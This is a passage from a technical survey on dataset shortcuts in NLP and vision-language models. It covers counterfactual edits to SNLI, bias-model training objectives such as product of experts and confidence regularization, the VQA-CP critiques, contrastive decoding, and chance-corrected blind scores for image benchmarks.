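| Hypothesis-only | 1,700 originals and 6,600 edits | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
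| Hypothesis-only | 6,600 edits | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| BERT, both sentences | 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| BERT, both sentences | 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| BERT, both sentences | 1,700 originals and 6,600 edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

The score of 15.4% is far below chance because each hypothesis appears with two edited premises, one for each label other than the original. A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer both times. The classifier gets both items wrong if that answer is the original label, and gets one of the two right otherwise. A classifier that is right on 69% of the originals should therefore score about (100 − 69)/2, or 15.5%.

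The edits lowered hypothesis-only accuracy on the originals from 60.2% to 44.0% with the number of training items held at 8,300. This is still nine points above the majority baseline of 34.7%. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage mainly to the original items, because it vanished when they trained on edits alone. The label counts suggest another explanation. The same hypothesis appears under all three labels in an original and its two premise edits, so it gives no cue to the label. Without the original, the hypothesis appears only under the two labels its wording does not suggest. This reverses the cue and can cancel any cue in the edited hypotheses. Adding the originals stops this cancellation, so on this reading the nine points come from the edited hypotheses.

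BERT trained on edits scored 20 points higher on edited premises and 3.5 points higher on edited hypotheses than BERT trained on the same number of originals, but about four points lower on the originals. The same process produced the edits in the training and test sets, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the editors' habits. On edited hypotheses, the model trained on 500,000 ordinary items did better than the one trained on edits.

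The encouraging results on other kinds of text came from a parallel experiment with film reviews. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on film reviews and their edited versions, compared with 80.0% after training on as many unedited film reviews. On Yelp reviews, the scores were 89.4% and 85.3%. But a review is a single text, so the experiment did not test whether edits help a model relate two parts of an input.

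### Ordinary data of the same size

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test for natural language inference. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented items, on each of five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They scored the models on MultiNLI as an out-of-distribution test.

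Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding ordinary items helped at least as much. One likely reason is that the ordinary sample is more varied. It contains about 60,200 different four-word sequences, while the augmented set contains about 42,500 because an edit repeats most of the text it started from.

One diagnostic test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase contains a negation but doesn't affect the correct label. On this test, the augmented model scored below both the model trained on ordinary data and the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. The edits therefore did harm in this case, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

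Joshi and He (2021) confirmed this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by counting how often hypotheses with a negation word were labeled as contradictions. The share was higher in the augmented data than in the originals. The extra contradictions must come from edited hypotheses, because the premise edits and the originals together pair every hypothesis with each label equally often. On MultiNLI items whose hypothesis has a negation but does not contradict the premise, training on edits gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary data.

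### Edits that are too narrow

Joshi and He also offer a more general explanation. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number stays the same while the label changes. Within these pairs, the number is then as little help in predicting the label as a real artifact is.

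The drawback appears in a small linear model that uses their assumptions with simpler numbers. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model have three input features: how well the verbs match, how well the numbers match, and a cue. Each equals y plus random noise with a variance of 1. A least-squares model trained on the originals gives all three the same weight.

Adding an edited copy of every item, with the label and the verb feature reversed, removes the correlation of the number feature and the cue with the label across each pair. Both therefore get a weight of zero. If the editors reverse the verb and number features together, only the cue gets a weight of zero.

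| Training data | Weights (verb, number, cue) | Accuracy if the cue still holds | If the cue is pure noise | If the cue is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Originals and verb edits | 0.50, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Originals and edits to both | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Narrow edits remove the cue but also discard half of the valid evidence. They help when the cue predicts the opposite answer in the new data, but hurt when it no longer predicts the answer at all. Editing both features works better than narrow edits in every case.

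Joshi and He prove a version of this in which the cue is pure noise at test time. They measure each feature's strength by the square of its average size, and conclude that narrow edits do worse than no edits when the edited features supply less than 76.7% of the valid strength. However, they leave out the correlation between edited and unedited valid features that arises because both follow the label. Including it lowers the threshold to 50%, so narrow edits can still do worse than no edits, but in fewer cases than the paper states.

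To test the idea on SNLI, they sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. They compared this model with one trained on 1,400 ordinary items.

| Training data | Test: word swaps | Test: insertions | Test: changed numbers | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
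| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions did best on edits of their own type, but did worse than a model trained on ordinary data for the other types shown. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different subsets, training on word swaps was at least as good as training on ordinary data for every type of edit, but training on insertions was still worse for word swaps, replaced phrases, numbers and negation.

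The amount of ordinary data in the mixture also matters. In a further experiment, they trained on 7,000 items, of which only 10% were edits, all of one type. Accuracy across all types rose from 71.4% to about 73%, and no type lost more than 1.5 points. The harm from narrow edits may therefore occur mostly when edits make up at least half of the training set.

With the total held at 1,400 items, using more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI. Adding more edits from the same collection did not keep improving it. The augmented data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 items. With the full augmented set, BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8%. Joshi and He think RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining lets it learn the same features from the few useful examples in ordinary data. This agrees with what Tu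 and colleagues found about exceptions.

### Why edits can help, and what they cost

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favorable account. It starts with a valid feature that determines the label and a cue that is correlated with that feature because both have a common cause. If a linear model measures the valid feature perfectly, it gives the cue no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the model also uses the cue, which supplies some of the information lost to noise. When the common cause, each feature's own variation and the measurement noise all have a variance of 1, the noise lowers the valid feature's weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the cue's from 0 to 0.2.

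They argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of meaning acts like this noise. When an editor sets the valid feature to fit a chosen label, the edit breaks that feature's link with the common cause, so the cue becomes useless even if the model still measures the valid feature badly.

This predicts that replacing the words that people mark as relevant with random ones will especially hurt performance on new kinds of text, and that replacing the other words will hurt it little there or even help. In experiments with film reviews, the results for a simple linear classifier fit this prediction. Replacing the edited words lowered its score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp reviews.

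The result for language inference is less clear. Scrambling the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, and scrambling the unmarked words also lowered it, to 70.8%. Each item had at least ten marked words, and many had more marked than unmarked words, so scrambling the marked words destroyed more text. Kaushik and colleagues say this is why the results differ from those for reviews, but it also makes the comparison weaker evidence for their account.

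The account explains why the edited features are worth learning, and Joshi and He don't dispute that. Their objection is about the valid features that editors don't change.

Cheap edits may also be worthwhile. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, worked with BoolQ, which pairs a passage with a yes/no question. Workers changed up to four words of a question, usually to reverse the answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, first in groups and later one at a time, and the researchers removed questions that received inconsistent answers.

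They held the budget constant and varied the cost of an edit relative to that of a new question. An edit cost them $0.20, and they estimated that a new question would cost $0.60. At those prices, an original with three edits costs as much as two new questions, so a budget for 1,500 new questions buys 3,000 questions if each original comes with three edits. With this budget, the edits improved accuracy by about 10% on a contrast set for BoolQ and by about 5% on yes/no questions from another dataset.

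The advantage remained when an edit cost 60% as much as a new question. At equal cost, the two kinds of data were about equally good on most of the tests, so the gains seem to come mostly from getting more questions for the same money. That requires edits to be cheaper than new questions, but Joshi and He cite the experiment with professional annotators by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues as evidence that an edit costs about as much as a new example. Joshi and He also found that using more of the BoolQ edits lowered performance on the other dataset.

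### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits much cheaper, but the edits are useful only if they are varied and correctly labelled. Early automatic methods were poor substitutes for human editors. Kaushik and colleagues used four text-rewriting systems to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. When trained with these rewrites, BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 83.3% when trained with human edits and 80.0% with ordinary reviews.

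*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, the December 2025 study of SNLI's two-word cues, uses a newer model:

1. It selects SNLI items whose hypotheses contain one of the 20 strongest cues for a label.
2. GPT-5-mini makes a small change to the premise and leaves the hypothesis alone. For example, it adds "inside" to a caption about boys on a trampoline, so that "The boys are outside" becomes false.
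3. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the change is small, the sentence natural and the label correct. The item stays only if both approve.
4. A small ELECTRA model that has already trained on SNLI trains further on 14,631 originals and their edits. In each pass through the data, it also sees 29,262 random SNLI items, with a new sample each time.

The study calls the last step dynamic balanced sampling. Its test set has 468 pairs made in the same way from SNLI's validation items.

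| Further training | SNLI validation set | Edited test, items right | Edited test, pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Originals, edits and random SNLI items | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The gain of 17.5 points on pairs is too large to be due to chance. Mixing in ordinary items did not increase the gain, but prevented most of the loss on SNLI. The study did not test a fixed sample of ordinary items, so the benefit of drawing a new sample each time is unproven.

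It is harder to say what the model learned, because the study has no test from outside its own process and no control model that trained further on the same number of ordinary items. The mix of labels could also inflate the result. The edits never have "neutral" as their target, so only a sixth of the edited test is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model that learned to answer "neutral" less often would score higher on the edited test and lower on SNLI, which could explain some of the drop to 84.1%.

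A model might also solve the pairs with a shortcut that uses both parts. If the language model's premises have a recognizable style, the model being trained could follow the hypothesis cue when a person wrote the premise and reverse it when the language model did. Kaushik and colleagues checked for something similar in their human edits by training BERT to tell originals from edits. It scored 64.8% for premises and 69.7% for hypotheses, close to the majority baseline of 66.7%. The December study reports no such check.

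Its label check is also weaker than the use of two judges suggests, because one judge is the model that wrote the edit and both are shown the intended label before they decide.

Other systems use a model to check labels. *Macro* (2026) generates edits in several languages and adds an edit to the training data only if a model assigns it the target label. This removes many failed edits, but it also removes correct edits that the model mislabels, and those may be the most useful for training.

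A builder can make the edits more varied by specifying the types of change. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) has a language model rewrite MultiNLI items in seven ways, including changes to word overlap, negation, length and voice. These rewrites keep the correct label, so they train a model to ignore such changes, whereas counterfactual edits train it to respond to changes that alter the label. *CORE* (2022) retrieves existing text before editing and compares its edits with an equal number of additional ordinary examples.

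Recent results on accuracy are mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), model-written edits generally improved robustness on a topic classification task. On XNLI, a multilingual version of the inference task, the edits consistently reduced robustness in English, although edits in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *Macro* tested only topic classification, where directly generated edits lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two datasets. Only the system trained to write better edits improved accuracy on both. So for English premise-hypothesis pairs, newer generators have not overturned the finding of Huang and colleagues.

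### A procedure

The evidence supports using counterfactual edits as a targeted supplement, with a comparison that could show them to be useless.

1. **Keep the leaking part fixed.** Run a baseline on each part, and edit the part that gives away less. For SNLI, that means editing premises. If both parts leak, each pair needs the crossed design of the symmetric set.
2. **Make one edit for every other label, and keep the original.** With three labels, each original needs two edits. A single edit leaves one label out, and edits without originals reverse the cue.
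3. **Set quotas for types of edit.** Ask for changed actions, numbers, places and relationships, as well as insertions and deletions. Count the types again after filtering, because a label check may remove most of one type.
4. **Check labels blind.** People, or a model that did not write the edits, should label the items without seeing the target. Have people check a random sample and report how many labels are wrong.
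5. **Look for new cues.** The baseline on the fixed part should fall to the majority baseline. Then run one on the edited part, and train a classifier to distinguish originals from edits.
6. **Mix the edits with ordinary data.** A share of about 10% is a cautious start, since it caused little loss in Joshi and He's experiment. Increase it only if the results improve.
7. **Train a comparison model on equally many items.** If 1,000 originals have 2,000 edits, the comparison set should have the same originals and 2,000 new ordinary items. If an edit costs 60% as much as a new item, a second comparison at equal cost would add only 1,200. Both models should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps, with several random seeds.
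8. **Test outside the editing process.** Use the ordinary test split, data from another source, items on which the known cue misleads, and a contrast set that other people wrote, scored by pairs.

If the augmented model wins only on edits from its own process, the money is better spent on ordinary examples.

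## Training against a bias model

New and edited examples cost money and can introduce new cues. A team can instead keep its data and change the training objective so that repeating a cue's predictions does little to lower the main model's loss. Most of these methods use a bias model, a second model that the team limits to the cue. For language inference, this is often a hypothesis-only classifier.

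### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine the two models as a product of experts:

1. Train the bias model on one part of the input, then freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the loss from these combined probabilities, and update only the main model.
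4. At test time, discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

If p holds the main model's probabilities and b the bias model's, the combined probabilities are softmax(log p + log b).

| | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the first label is correct, the loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17, compared with 0.92 for the main model alone. If the second label is correct, the loss is 2.54 instead of 1.20. The gap between the correct label's probability and 1 sets the size of the update. This gap is 0.16 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, so an exception to the cue changes the model almost six times as much as an example that follows it. In ordinary training, the ratio would be about 1.2.

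In the invented dataset where "not" is right for 950 of 1,000 items, the bias model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95. At the start of training, the 950 ordinary items push the main model's weight on "not" upward by 950 × 0.05, and the 50 exceptions push it downward by 50 × 0.95. Both products are 47.5, so the two pushes cancel. Every item still pushes the weight on the relation upward, so the main model can learn the relation without first learning the cue and then outweighing it.

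Ideally, the combined probabilities match the true p(label | premise, hypothesis), and the bias model supplies p(label | hypothesis). The main model must then supply the first divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, this quotient is proportional to p(premise | hypothesis, label), so the main model picks the label that makes the premise most likely given the hypothesis. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) start from that quantity in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, because cues in the hypothesis can't reveal which premise goes with it.

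### When the cue is only sometimes reliable

Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the input. To see what happens when this assumption fails, they added a token to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis as an artificial cue. In one version, the token named the correct label 80% of the time. In another, it named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label. In a third, a marker at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the token was 90% reliable or random, but the bias model saw only the token. The table gives accuracy on test items with random tokens.

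| Training method | Token names the label | Token rules out a label | Marker shows reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixture | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting weights each example by 1 minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. It did badly in the second version because that probability was about 0.5 for almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

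Product of experts did worst in the third version. When the marker showed that the token was random, the main model learned to offset the bias model's unreliable prediction by lowering the probability of the label the token indicated. The bias model was removed at test time, but the main model still gave that label an average probability of only 22.5%, instead of 33%.

The learned mixture lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias model on each example x:

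p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Here g(x) is a learned, non-negative number. It fell to almost zero when the marker showed a random token and averaged 1.91 otherwise. But the model can set g(x) to zero everywhere, which makes training ordinary again. Clark and colleagues discourage this with an entropy penalty, which raises the loss when the bias model's scaled probabilities are nearly equal.

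The penalty's strength needs tuning, and they had no validation data with a suitable shift, so they tuned it on the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. The penalized mixture raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 51.8 on a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages, but lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary SQuAD.

A bias model can also receive both parts of the input, as long as it can use only superficial features. Training against such a model can address shortcuts that span both parts. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier based on how many words the two sentences shared. Simple reweighting worked best on HANS, raising BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for product of experts.

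### The cost on ordinary items

Training does little to teach the main model another way to solve an example that the bias model already solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found in *Mind the Trade-off* that this explained most of the accuracy that product of experts lost on ordinary MultiNLI items. Adding the bias model back at test time restored that accuracy but also the failure on HANS.

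Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example but teaches the model to be less sure of the easy ones. They first train a teacher, an ordinary copy of the main model. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities t according to β, the probability that the bias model gives the correct label, and train the main model to reproduce the result:

targetⱼ = tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β)

Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With a β of 0.8, the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. With a β of 0.1, the first target is still 0.87.

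The next table shows BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI after training with a hypothesis-only bias model. The last column is an estimate from the other two, based on the 53.9% of items that Gururangan and colleagues' classifier labelled correctly.

| Training method | Whole test set | Hard subset | Easy subset (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 76.8 | 91 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 | 85 |
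| Learned mixture | 79.5 | 79.2 | 80 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.1 | 78.3 | 89 |

The learned mixture almost closed the gap between easy and hard items, but mostly by doing worse on the easy ones. A narrower gap alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to use the premise. Confidence regularization lowered the overall score by only half a point, but it improved results on hard items only half as much as product of experts did.

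With a bias model based on word overlap, confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MultiNLI accuracy unchanged. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so some of the gain didn't depend on the bias model.

The methods help less when a dataset has few exceptions to the cue. In a dataset of Quora question pairs, where the task is to spot duplicates, word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training pairs. Utama and colleagues trained models on this dataset and tested them on PAWS, whose question pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. BERT with ordinary training recognized only 9.8% of the non-duplicates. Confidence regularization raised this to 19.8% and product of experts to 49.9%, but product of experts also lowered accuracy on true duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs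 to the training data helped more, especially in combination with confidence regularization. Overall accuracy on PAWS then reached 71.6% with ordinary training and 77.1% with confidence regularization.

On the symmetric fact-checking test of Schuster and colleagues, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 57.9% to 61.7%, the same as Schuster's reweighting. This 3.8-point gain is well below the one *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reported on the same test.

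### Removing the cue from the representation

Another approach tries to keep the cue out of the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, attach a second classifier that sees only this representation and tries to predict the label. The training loss is

L = L(premise and hypothesis) + λ · L(hypothesis only)

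The second classifier learns to lower its loss. The method reverses the sign of this classifier's gradient before passing it to the network that encodes the hypothesis. This trains the network to make the second classifier fail.

The second classifier failed, but the encoder's output still contained the cue. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, that classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, probably because the word vectors fed into the encoder already contain the cue. A low score for the classifier used in training therefore doesn't prove that the cue is gone, and researchers need to train a new one to check.

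The companion paper, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested the same method on data from other sources. Models trained on SNLI improved on 9 of 12 other test sets, mostly by less than two points, after the researchers tuned the settings on each target's development set. Accuracy on SNLI's hard subset fell from 68.0% to 66.3%. The largest gain, 6.5 points on SPR, raised accuracy to 59.0%, which is below SPR's majority baseline of 65.4%.

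The aim is also questionable for language inference, because cue words such as "not" often help determine the correct label. Product of experts avoids this problem because it discourages a prediction but leaves the model free to represent the word.

### Visual questions with changed priors

Much of the work on these objectives used VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a visual question-answering test that *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced. Its second version rearranges the questions of VQA v2, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes. The builders sorted questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped all items with the same type and answer, and assigned each group at random to training or test. As a result, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model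 that has learned the typical training answers does badly, and one question-only model scored 16%.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, train the main model together with a question-only branch. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the method multiplies the main model's score for that answer by it:

training score = main score × σ(question-only score)

RUBi trains the model alongside a branch that sees only the question. In the paper's example, the question asks for the color of a banana, and the branch favors yellow. This lowers the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. RUBi discards the branch after training, as in product of experts. The method raised the base model's accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1%, but lowered it from 63.1% to 61.2% when the model was trained and tested on VQA v2.

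Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, keep the question-only branch at test time and subtract its effect. Their model adds up three scores for each answer, from the question (z_q), the image (z_v) and the two together (z_k). It then subtracts what the question would have produced by itself:

final score = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

The learned constant c replaces both missing scores and is the same for every answer. Suppose c is 0, "yellow" gets 3 from the question and 0 from the image, and "green" gets 0 from the question and 2 from the image. "Yellow" ranks first on the plain sum, with 3 against 2 for "green". After the subtraction, "yellow" scores 0 and "green" scores 0.57.

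Niu and colleagues compared several methods on the same underlying model. One of them, HINT, uses human records of which image regions matter to each question.

| Training method | VQA-CP: all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.7 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
| HINT | 46.7 | 67.3 | 10.6 | 45.9 | 63.4 |
| RUBi | 44.2 | 67.1 | 17.5 | 39.6 | not reported |
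| Learned mixture | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 | 63.3 |
| Learned mixture with entropy penalty | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 56.4 |
| Counterfactual subtraction | 53.6 | 91.2 | 13.0 | 45.0 | 63.5 |

### Whether the gains come from the image

Most of the improvement in this table is on yes/no questions. On "other" questions, which ask about things like colors and objects, only the penalized mixture beat ordinary training, by about one point. It also lost seven points on VQA v2.

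Teney and colleagues explain why yes/no scores can rise so much even when a model gets no better at using the image. Within a question type, answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. If 80% of the training answers to one type are "yes" and 80% of the test answers are "no", a program that always picks the rarer training answer will score 80% without using the image. They found that even drawing answers at random could beat the best published results on some question types.

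"On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing" criticizes three common practices. Most methods rely on knowing how the test set was built. Many researchers also choose settings and stopping points on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Finally, researchers usually check ordinary performance by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced, so reversing the training frequencies has little effect. Testing the same trained copy on data with the training set's answer frequencies and on data with different ones would reveal the reversal.

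The results of Niu and colleagues fit this criticism. Their method scored 91.2% on yes/no questions in VQA-CP, where the priors changed between training and test, but 82.5% in VQA v2, where they did not. A model that had stopped using the priors should not score higher because they changed. The higher score suggests that the subtraction pushes the model toward answers that were rare in training, which VQA-CP rewards.

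Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined methods that, like HINT, train a model to rely on the relevant part of the image. Training with random, meaningless regions improved VQA-CP scores about as much as training with the regions people had marked. They conclude that the extra training signal only kept models from fitting the typical answers too closely. The three also worked on the critique by Teney and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent. RUBi's own check is consistent with this conclusion. The correlation between its attention and human attention rose only from 0.431 to 0.443, and the correlation fell slightly for one of the two other models tested.

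Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that the earlier tests were unfair to such methods. The image features given to models often lacked the information needed for the answer, so a model could attend to the right region and still learn nothing useful. In their experiments, the methods worked much better when the input contained that information. This suggests that attention training can help under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the earlier gains on VQA-CP came from using the image.

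VQA-CP at least breaks the cue it targets, unlike many out-of-distribution tests. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on other question-answering datasets with direct measurements of reliance on five shortcuts. One shortcut is choosing an answer because it is close to words from the question, and another is choosing the first name in the passage when the question asks "who". The paper measured reliance as the drop in accuracy on items where the shortcut didn't apply. Some of the datasets predicted this reliance less well than an ordinary in-distribution test did, partly because they shared the shortcuts with the training data. A bias-model method could therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut and show no gain, or even a loss, on such a dataset. It needs a test on which the particular cue is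 known to fail, plus one with a different kind of shift to catch overcorrection.

### Subtracting the partial-input prediction during decoding

A language model that writes its answer word by word can apply the same subtraction without any new training. This is a form of contrastive decoding. At each step, the model runs once with the full input and once without the passage or image, and scores each possible next word w by

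(1 + α) · log p(w | context, question) − α · log p(w | question)

α sets the strength of the subtraction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The subtraction performs at test time the division that the main model learns during training in product of experts.

Suppose a passage says that a company has moved its head office to Lyon, but the model's training text mostly placed the office in Paris. The table uses invented probabilities and an α of 1.

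| Next word | With the passage | Without it | After subtraction | After subtraction, with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Paris | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| An unsuitable rare word | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.74 | excluded |

The subtraction moves "Lyon" ahead of "Paris", but a rare word scores highest because its probability rose a thousandfold from almost nothing. A cutoff prevents this by excluding any word whose probability given the passage is less than, say, a tenth of the top word's.

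The second run roughly doubles the computation for each word, though it can add less when the removed passage or image is long. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

The result depends on how one represents the missing part. A blank image or an absent passage may be unfamiliar to the model, so its prediction may not reflect what it would infer from the question. Niu and colleagues compared two alternatives in their simpler setting, using another underlying model. Treating all answers as equally likely when an input was missing gave 55.1% accuracy on VQA-CP. Weighting answers by how often each appeared in training gave 38.1%, slightly below ordinary training.

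Subtraction also penalizes remembered answers that are correct. If a photograph is too dark to show the color of a banana, "yellow" is still the best guess, and a large α makes the model less likely to give it. A developer should therefore choose α using a set that includes items where the usual answer is right and items where the context contradicts it.

Decoding also cannot repair a model that ignores the context completely. The model's predictions with and without the context are then identical, so the terms with α cancel and the original answer remains. Decoding can only amplify the model's existing use of the context, whereas training against a bias model can, in principle, teach it to use the context more.

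## Checking that a vision-language test needs the image

Only a test that requires the image can show whether a training or decoding method makes a model use it. The usual check is the blind score, a model's accuracy when researchers withhold the image or video. Several groups measured blind scores for recent models in 2026, and their results range from nearly zero to most of the score with the image or video. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in question format, prompt wording and how refusals are treated.

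### High scores without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six tests but left the prompts unchanged, so the prompts still told the models to answer from an image. Three tests cover medicine (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for general medicine), and the other three are MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and divided each model's score without images by its score with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests near the top.

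The models rarely mentioned that the image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, they answered without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the text of a Texas license plate. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. When they added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

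They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's text gives away answers. But the small model was trained on questions from the same source and the radiologists were not, so its higher score doesn't show that the radiologists or the larger models were guessing. Cross-validation on a test's own text gives the same kind of evidence.

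Test builders who look for guessable questions often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared such a prompt with one that didn't mention the missing image, and GPT-5.1 scored lower with the guessing prompt on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 subjects and higher in five. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image, and then uses patterns that it ignores when guessing. That is possible, but the guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, and the comparison covers only one model. Either way, a blind score from a single prompt can underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. Naming the test in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on both tests where they tried it.

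### Correcting the ratio for chance

Correct guesses raise the ratio, so it can be well above zero even when a model has learned nothing from the text. The VQA-RAD questions in the study all have yes/no answers, so a model that guesses at random without the images will get about half of them right. If it scores 80% with the images, its ratio is 50/80, or about 63%.

Subtracting chance from both scores removes most of this effect:

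corrected ratio = (blind score − chance) / (score with images − chance)

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (43.8%) without images and scored 61.5% with them. The ratio of the two scores is 0.71. If chance is 20%, as it is with five options, subtracting it from both scores gives a corrected ratio of 23.8/41.5, or 0.57. The table applies the same correction to all the models and tests for which the paper gives blind counts, with chance at 25% for MMMU-Pro's four options.

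| Test | Model | Blind | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
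| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
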